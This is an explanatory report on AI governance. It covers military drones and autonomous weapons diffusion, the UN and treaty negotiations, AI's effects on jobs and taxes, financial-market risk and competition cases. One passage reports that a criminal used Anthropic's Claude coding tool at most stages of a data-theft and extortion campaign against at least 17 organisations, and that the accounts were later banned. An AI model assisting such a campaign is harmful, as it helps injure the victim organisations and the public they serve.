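Employees may be more useful as witnesses. An engineer with a security clearance might see a military use that the company's executives cannot, and can report it to an inspector general or Congress. Soldiers can also report what they see, and they have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. If AI takes over more of their work, fewer people will be able to refuse such orders or report what happened.

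## Can rules keep up as military AI spreads?

The Pentagon's policies and contracts bind only American forces and their suppliers. Other armies and some armed groups are acquiring similar tools, some much faster than others.

### What decides who adopts a weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that two things decide who adopts a military innovation. One is the cost per unit, which is lower if civilian industry already makes the technology. The other is how much an armed force has to change the way it recruits, trains, promotes and fights.

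Expensive innovations stay with rich states. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation favour forces that are young or used to experimenting. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, so few navies have ever mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA already had their own methods and command structures and did not adopt it, while many newer groups did.

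A drone with targeting software can be cheap. Ukrainian units fly small attack drones that cost about $500 each. In 2025 the software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that year that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

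At the middle of those ranges, an army needs about 6.7 ordinary drones per hit (1/0.15), which cost $3,300. With guidance, it needs about 1.3 (1/0.75), which cost $2,700. Guidance saves a modest amount of money, but each hit also takes a fifth as many flights, and pilots need less skill.

A large command system is harder to adopt. The American military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's workers protested against, combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help officers find and choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for it to about $1.3 billion. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, found that an American army corps using Maven could run its targeting with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps achieved this reduction through years of exercises in which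 soldiers and engineers changed the software and procedures together. NATO bought a version in 2025, so smaller allies can share the cost, but each must still retrain its own staff.

Horowitz's theory predicts that guided drones will spread widely and that command systems will stay with a few powerful militaries and their allies. In a 2018 article on AI, he added that leading militaries keep their advantage longer when a military application has no civilian counterpart.

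An army that wants to use even cheap drones by the million has to do some reorganising. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo dated 30 November.

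### What the war in Ukraine shows

Small firms build much of Ukraine's drone fleet. Ukrainian officials say the country had seven drone manufacturers before the Russian invasion of 2022 and about 500 by 2025. They also say domestic makers supplied about 96 per cent of the drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024. Many of these firms assemble their drones from civilian motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards, often from China. Estimates of the Chinese share vary widely, and Ukrainian firms have been replacing some of the parts with their own. Large foreign companies matter more for the systems that connect the drones, such as Palantir's software and Musk's Starlink.

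Documented autonomy in Ukraine's drones is limited. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it produced that year. Most of their guidance covers only the end of the flight. A pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person still chooses the target, so these drones are less autonomous than the ones Nye describes, which decide when to fire.

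Drones that search for targets by themselves also exist. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed forces have used them in a few cases but not widely. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) makes a broader claim, that forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from better navigation to choosing whom to attack, so that report is poor evidence that the weapons were fully autonomous.

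Chip controls offer little help here. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer sold for robots and cameras, in the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets on its own. The module is far too weak to meet the American thresholds for advanced chips. It reached Russia even though separate sanctions already banned its sale there.

Governments' reactions have also depended on who was using the weapons. Chesterman observes that many governments quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathised with its defence against Russia. Their tolerance is understandable, but a later user with a less popular cause can cite it as a precedent.

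### Drones and AI in the hands of armed groups

The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes the Global Peace Index, counted 91 non-state groups that carried out at least one drone attack in 2023, up from six in 2018. A group that dropped one grenade from a hobby drone counts the same as the Houthis in Yemen, who fly long-range drones built with Iranian help. The count is therefore a measure of how many groups have used drones in attacks and is a poor guide to how dangerous each group is.

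There is much less evidence that armed groups use AI. Most of the public cases involve propaganda, such as the AI-generated news presenters that Islamic State supporters put in their videos in 2024. Commercial drones also contain software that keeps them stable or follows a moving person, so a group that flies them may be using some AI without having developed any. Groups could be hiding more advanced use, although a group that had mastered autonomous attacks would have reasons to advertise it.

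Cybercrime gives clearer evidence that AI can replace skilled helpers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped at most stages, from finding vulnerable systems to estimating how much each victim might pay. Anthropic found the campaign and banned the accounts, but no company could have done this to a criminal running an open-weight model.

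### Does open technology arm small groups?

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, predicted much of this in *Power to the People* (2019). She distinguishes closed technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments develop and guard, from open ones, which anyone can buy and adapt. Dynamite was open. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for uses such as mining, and within two decades anarchists and Irish nationalists were bombing cities with it. The Kalashnikov rifle later spread to insurgents around the world.

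Cronin found that violent groups rarely adopt the newest technology. They prefer tools that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and good enough, and they often combine several of them. A hobby drone carrying a grenade is one example. She expects AI to make such combinations more dangerous because it could let a small group do things that used to take an army.

The main objection is that owning a technology is different from using it well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a lot of money, trained scientists and its own chemical plant. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. Islamic State modified commercial drones to drop small bombs during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, but its drone campaign shrank as it lost the territory that held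 its workshops.

Supply also limits non-state groups. Ukraine produced nearly two million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. No group without a state behind it has shown comparable capacity, and the Houthis' best weapons depend on parts from Iran.

Skill and supply are not equally secure limits, though. Guidance software removes some of the need for a trained pilot, and an AI model can help someone work out why a home-made device keeps failing. A group that wants to hold a front line needs a large supply of drones, but one that wants to kill a politician or close an airport might need only a few. Cronin's argument is therefore strongest for assassination, sabotage and cybercrime. It is weaker for conventional war, where numbers and organisation matter, and for weapons that require rare materials.

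### The UN talks, from 2013 to September 2026

Efforts to write international rules began before most of these weapons existed. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. In 2014 the subject came before members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty under which states restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on it since 2017.

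The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a treaty that all the others support. Votes in other forums have been lopsided. In December 2024, for example, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

Chesterman attributes much of the delay to disputes over the terms "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control". A narrow definition can exempt nearly every weapon. China's 2018 proposal set several conditions, including that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started, and few commanders would want such a weapon. Ships' defensive guns, which have fired at incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s, can fall under a broad definition. The United States has preferred the wording of the Pentagon's directive, which gives commanders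 more discretion.

The wording of a ban determines which guided drones it covers. A ban on drones that search a field for any tank might not cover a drone that follows a tank its pilot has chosen, even though a software update could give that drone the ability to search. Partly for this reason, Maas doubts that governments can ban AI techniques, which also have civilian uses. He sees more progress on bans tied to a particular use, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

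Chesterman also notes that the states most able to deploy autonomous weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The experts' final session, in September 2026, followed this pattern. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed requirements for the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", for users to consider ethics, and for people to review targets that AI had identified. Each country's delegation had about ten legal experts. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

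Several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so American negotiators were resisting international commitments similar to rules their own forces already had to follow. Those rules may not last either, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By late September it had not published a new version.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the experts' report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It was up to the convention's members, who met in Geneva in November, to decide whether to start negotiations.

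### The decision of 21 November 2026

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and around 100 countries supported binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the week:

1. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.
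2. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and a new passage implied that the protocol would mostly clarify existing law.
3. On Friday the supporters of a treaty accepted an "instrument" that would mix binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
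5. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies describe the same outcome. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and says that Russia's opposition weakened the result. ABC News likewise reports that campaigners mostly blamed Russia. The United States had less need to object while Russia was objecting, so it is hard to know what Washington would have accepted by itself. The Science Diplomat, a newsletter, reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

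The members agreed to work out an instrument by 2028. They did not settle whether it will be binding, what it will prohibit or which weapons it will cover, and they will have to adopt it by consensus. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat quoted by Geo News was a little more hopeful, because a protocol "remains a possibility" and the talks have a short deadline. Even with that deadline, the Pentagon plans to have its new command running before the talks finish.

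### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also tried commitments that don't require every state to agree. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These measures are useful, but the declaration doesn't provide for inspectors or penalties.

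A separate series of summits has lost support from the largest powers. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the call to action at the 2023 summit in The Hague. A similar number endorsed the next document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Voluntary texts avoid the veto that stalls the Geneva talks, but the countries that would have used a veto can decline to sign. Trump and Xi later reached an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions, which covers the two most important countries that did not sign, though its scope is unclear.

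### What made the landmine treaty bind

Campaigners who have given up on consensus want to do what the opponents of landmines did. In 1996 members of the same weapons convention agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined.

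The ban was simple enough to apply. It covers mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, no matter who laid them or how carefully. Members had four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, although many have needed extensions. They report on their progress every year and have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Public disgust at the injuries also made mines embarrassing to sell, which reduced the trade even among countries outside the treaty.

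The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia's absence mattered most after it invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because they did not want to face Russia without a weapon it was free to use. Armed groups cannot join a treaty between states. About fifty have signed a separate pledge against mines through the Swiss organisation Geneva Call, but others still make their own mines.

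An autonomous weapons treaty without the major powers would be open to the same pressure. A government on Russia's border would be unlikely to give up drones that can operate despite jamming while Russia kept its own. The treaty could still restrain its members and discourage companies from selling the weapons.

### What made the chemical weapons treaty bind

Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States, Russia and China. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. Governments negotiated the convention by consensus, so the consensus rule does not always prevent a treaty. The difference was that Washington and Moscow both wanted one. They agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and the convention opened for signature in 1993.

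Governments that gave up chemical weapons had less to lose than they would by giving up autonomous ones. Chesterman attributes much of the modern taboo against gas to the suffering it caused in the First World War, but masks and protective suits also limit its value against a prepared army. Guided drones are among the most useful weapons in Ukraine, and a government that expects them to decide its next war will ask for much stronger assurances before giving them up.

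The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach to civilian technology could help with AI. It bans all toxic chemicals, not just those on a list, unless the owner holds them for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a suitable quantity. The ban therefore covers newly invented poisons without needing an amendment. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly ban uses, such as letting weapons choose and attack human targets on their own, a ban the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021. But compliance would be harder to verify. Inspectors can take samples at a chemical plant and watch workers destroy a stockpile, as they did until the last declared stocks were gone in 2023. Deleting a drone's targeting software proves little, because its owner can keep a copy.

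Even with inspectors, the Chemical Weapons Convention did not stop every violation. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Islamic State also used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria.

The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches armed groups indirectly by requiring each member state to make the groups' chemical weapons activities a crime. That gives police a reason to act before an attack and chemical suppliers a reason to report suspicious orders. A similar law on autonomous weapons could cover companies that sell guidance kits. It would do less against a group that installs open-source image recognition on a hobby computer. Police might have a better chance of catching that group when it tried to buy explosives.

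## Who can respond to AI's effects on jobs, taxes and financial markets?

Diplomats in Geneva are still deciding what their rules on autonomous weapons will cover. Governments are better equipped to respond to AI's economic effects, because they already have labour ministries, tax offices, central banks and competition authorities. But these bodies often learn of changes late, and some face retaliation from abroad when they act.

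### How many jobs are missing

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–19 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the current total at about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that path. White-collar employment has fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs.

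The 1.5 million figure is a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent against a projection, so it depends on the projection being right. There would be no shortfall if white-collar employment without AI would have grown two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than projected. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, since it funds retraining and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

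Better evidence supports the claim about hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can do. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

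Adopting AI need not reduce a company's employment. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the productivity gain, which may lead a company to grow and hire, from the change in which tasks still need people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell mainly where people use AI to replace human work, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist them.

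The main dispute is over timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, their preferred explanation is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after allowing for an occupation's exposure to interest rates. They also concede that some of the trends began before generative AI, that the gap shrinks once they account for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. Interest rates could explain the start of the decline, but they are a weaker explanation for why the gap has kept widening since August 2025.

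Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, asked how much of the general slowdown in job-finding comes from exposed workers. The overall chance of leaving unemployment is the average of each group's chance, weighted by its share of the unemployed. Suppose an exposed group makes up 20 per cent of the unemployed and its monthly chance falls from 40 to 30 per cent, while everyone else's falls from 40 to 35 per cent. The exposed group's fall lowers the average by two percentage points, and everyone else's lowers it by four. In the real data, workers with steady careers in exposed occupations had the largest fall but accounted for at most a third of the total decline since mid-2023, while less exposed workers accounted for about half.

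*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. These findings can both be true because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed, and a problem in a few subjects may barely change the average for all graduates. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

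Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that AI is reducing the hiring of young people in some occupations, but weak evidence that it has caused mass unemployment.

### What the AI companies know

A developer can see that law firms use its model to review contracts, but not whether those firms have hired fewer trainees. The tax office has the firms' payroll records but cannot see their prompts. Researchers could learn a lot by linking the two, but American companies have no general duty to share usage data. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) concludes that government, researchers and the public all lack detailed, timely and impartial data.

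Official statistics are also getting worse. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that fewer people are answering the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys. The department has asked technology companies for data to supplement them and promised to publish the findings. But a company that chooses what to share can leave out data that reflects badly on it. FedScoop notes that the Yale researchers had already found the AI companies' own data imperfect.

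Congress could make the sharing compulsory. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their workforces every quarter. Warner's next bill, introduced with a different Republican, provides only for voluntary disclosure (U.S. Senate, *S. 4476*, 2026). A July 2026 bill described by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) would keep the sharing of usage data voluntary but require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also create a research hub in the Labor Department, as the Trump administration's AI plan had already called for. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* suggests ways for such a hub to collect data often enough to be useful.

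Three states now require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York legislators passed a bill that would require broader reporting from private employers, and in August supporters were urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

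One weakness of layoff disclosures is that employers may give whichever reason suits them. The consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts in 2026 that employers attributed to AI, 21 per cent of all the cuts it recorded and up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. But New York added a question about automation to its official layoff notices in March 2025, and hardly any employer ticked the box in the first year. Companies may be willing to tell investors that AI is making them efficient but reluctant to tell a labour department that software replaced their staff.

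The other weakness is that a company files no notice when it decides not to hire someone. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) built the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* with the state's employment department. It uses unemployment insurance claims, so it does not rely on AI companies. But a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim, so the tracker will miss many of the people that the hiring studies describe.

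### Who can help the workers

American states run most unemployment insurance, and benefits vary widely. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers and pay benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent. This century the national rate has been that high only after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic. The longer benefits would therefore help in a sudden crash but might never start during a long, slow decline in hiring.

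Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will respond well, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Her group is working with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah instead. It began with more than $500 million, which is only about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

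The federal government has the power to do far more. Denmark has long spent well over 1 per cent of its national output on training and job-search help, while the United States has spent about a tenth of 1 per cent. But training aimed at exposed occupations would miss most of the problem if Borovičková and Macaluso are right. The Federal Reserve could help job-seekers in every occupation by cutting interest rates if inflation were low enough, but lower rates would not make employers give tasks back to people. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, but his proposal depends on the government being able to collect that revenue.

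### When wages turn into profits

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, and AI moves 5 per cent of national income from wages to profits. The tax collected on that money falls from 1.5 per cent of national income to 0.75 per cent. In an economy with a national income of $25 trillion, roughly that of the United States, the loss is about $190 billion a year.

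The rates in this example are not extreme. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent, but software and equipment at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. American payroll taxes pay for most of Social Security, the state pension, so the shift would affect pension funding early.

Growth could make up the lost revenue. If wages start at 60 per cent of national income, the government in the example collects 24 per cent of national income before the shift and 23.25 per cent after it, so national income would have to be 3.2 per cent larger to keep revenue the same. AI might well add that much over several years, but if the shift came from job losses, the government would also have more unemployed people to support.

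The calculation assumes that companies report the extra profit at home. A technology group can avoid this by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its software and charge the rest of the group for using it. The fees move taxable profit to that country from the places where the group has its customers and engineers. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. The table shows the effect on the example.

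| Where companies report the extra profit | Tax collected (% of national income) | Revenue lost (% of national income) |
|---|---|---|
| All at home | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two-thirds at home, one-third in a haven | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All abroad | 0 | 1.50 |

Countries that import AI can lose tax revenue. If a Portuguese insurer replaces clerks with an American model, Portugal loses the tax on their wages, and it usually cannot tax the developer's profit unless the developer has an office or staff there. It can still charge value-added tax on what people buy, wherever the seller books its profits. That makes consumption taxes attractive to small countries, but these taxes take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's.

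### How the global minimum tax lost American companies

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with at least €750 million in revenue should pay tax of at least 15 per cent in every country where they operate. If a subsidiary makes $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, the group owes another $100 million, leaving aside some deductions. The subsidiary's host country has the first right to collect it, then the parent company's country, then other countries where the group operates. This last rule was supposed to make the tax hard to escape, because one uncooperative government could not protect its companies.

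The United States objected to other governments taxing American companies' profits in third countries. President Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the deal. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from both the parent-country rule and the backup rule, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

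The minimum tax survived in part. Ireland, where many American technology companies book profits, can still charge them 15 per cent under its own law. But if a tax haven charges less, only the United States can collect the difference, under its own rules and at a somewhat lower minimum rate. This fits Drezner's theory rather well, because the tax made progress while the United States and Europe agreed, and the American exemption came when they disagreed.

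Digital services taxes have also survived in some countries and not in others. They tax a company's revenue from local users, usually at 2 or 3 per cent, wherever the company reports its profit. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 per cent tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. India had already abolished its 6 per cent levy on online advertising that April, during its own trade talks. Britain kept its 2 per cent tax, which raises around £800 million a year, in its trade deal with Washington. Such taxes would need rewriting for AI, because most cover online advertising, marketplaces and social media, and a chatbot subscription would often fall outside them.

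### Proposals to tax or share AI profits

Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax large technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund, which would support training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including Raimondo and several union leaders. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* covers the bill along with others on AI and job losses.

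AI executives have also proposed levies. In 2021 Altman suggested that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, which a public fund would hold for every adult citizen. Citizens would gain when AI companies rose in value, wherever those companies booked their profits, but they would also lose money in a crash. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government 3 per cent of the revenue from their models. On $100 billion of revenue that would raise $3 billion, less than 2 per cent of the $190 billion loss in the tax example. A levy on AI companies alone could pay for retraining, but it could not replace lost taxes on wages, because much of the profit from AI would go to the banks, retailers and manufacturers that use it.

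The International Monetary Fund (IMF) argued in 2024 against special taxes on AI, partly because they could slow productivity growth, and preferred stronger taxes on capital income in general. Under that approach, officials also don't have to decide whether a company's profit came from AI. Large countries can tax capital income whenever they choose, but a small country that acts alone risks driving investment away, which is why the gaps in the minimum tax matter.

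### AI share prices and debt

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that shares in AI companies looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp market correction had grown. The five largest companies made up nearly 30 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If those five fell by 40 per cent and every other share stayed the same, the index would fall by about 12 per cent. Savers in index funds would share the loss, though they had never chosen to invest in AI. Also that October, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, compared valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate correction, with tighter credit, would cut global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points.

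In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that markets were still vulnerable to a disorderly correction. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports similar concerns from Canada's banking supervisor and the American brokerage industry's regulator, including about small investors borrowing to buy shares.

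Central banks can make banks hold more capital, test whether banks would survive a crash, and lend to them if one happens, but they do not set share prices. In December 2025 the Bank of England reported forecasts that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. On the same day it lowered its estimate of the capital that British banks needed overall, partly because they were holding safer assets. A warning about AI therefore does not automatically lead to stricter rules.

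Supervisors also have limited information about lenders outside the banking system. In October 2025 Meta financed a data centre in Louisiana through a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, which kept most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Pension funds and insurers may hold such debt, and banks may have lent to the funds that bought it. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists this kind of private credit among the FSB's main concerns, along with AI and government bonds.

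### Shared models and shared suppliers

Banks and funds that rely on the same few AI models may all make the same trade at once. In October 1987, many American funds followed similar computer-driven strategies of selling as prices fell. Their sales pushed prices down further, triggering more sales, and contributed to a one-day fall of 22.6 per cent in the Dow Jones index. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI could produce similar herding. A supervisor who checks only one bank's model may miss this danger, because it depends on how many other firms use the same model. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board acknowledged that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this and lacked data.

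Shared suppliers are a more immediate problem. An Amazon cloud failure in October 2025 disrupted British banks such as Lloyds as well as American payment and trading apps. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey, in his letter, put cyber risk from frontier models ahead of every other threat to the financial system and told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". In June, the FSB had proposed good practices for using AI, and PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) describes the FSB's call for financial institutions to create safeguards.

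The FSB can only recommend, so the AI stability board that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed would need powers that the FSB has never had.

National and European authorities can do more. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes, and fine those that refuse to cooperate up to 1 per cent of their average daily worldwide revenue, every day for up to six months. The list left out OpenAI and Anthropic, although banks often use their models through the listed cloud businesses. Britain has had similar powers since January 2025, but a parliamentary committee complained a year later that the Treasury had not named any suppliers.

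### Competition cases

Competition authorities have the legal power to block mergers, ban unfair contracts and, in the United States and Europe, seek to break companies up. Their record against AI and cloud companies is mixed.

| Authority | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm | Nvidia gave up in February 2022 |
| British competition authority | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | No merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence but not control (March 2025) |
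| US Justice Department | Google's monopoly in search | Judge found it illegal in 2024 but refused to break up Google in September 2025 |
| European Commission | Google's online advertising business | Fine of €2.95 billion (September 2025) |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | Meta won at trial (November 2025) |
| Italian competition authority | Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp | Ordered Meta to suspend the policy (December 2025) |

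The Arm case was the clearest success, and it came before the deal closed. Later cases have to deal with a market that has already changed. In the Google case, Judge Amit Mehta treated AI chatbots as a reason for restraint because they had given Google new rivals. He still barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed. The Meta case took five years, and by the end the judge thought Meta was also competing with TikTok.

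Merger law is hard to apply to AI partnerships because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. Amazon and Google both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while selling it computing power, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded it had no jurisdiction over either deal. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid to license its models. The authority decided that this counted as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

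Rules for the whole market can avoid some of these difficulties. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a rival, and from January 2027 it is due to ban switching fees. A hospital or developer could then leave an expensive supplier without anyone first proving a monopoly in court. European authorities still face pressure from Washington, and Trump threatened trade retaliation within hours of the Google advertising fine. Competition law also cannot settle how fast or safely companies build AI, and it may obstruct an agreement among them to slow down.

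### When a town refuses a data centre

Local authorities can also slow AI by refusing permission for data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of the $64 billion was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked, so the figures overstate how much construction opponents stopped permanently.

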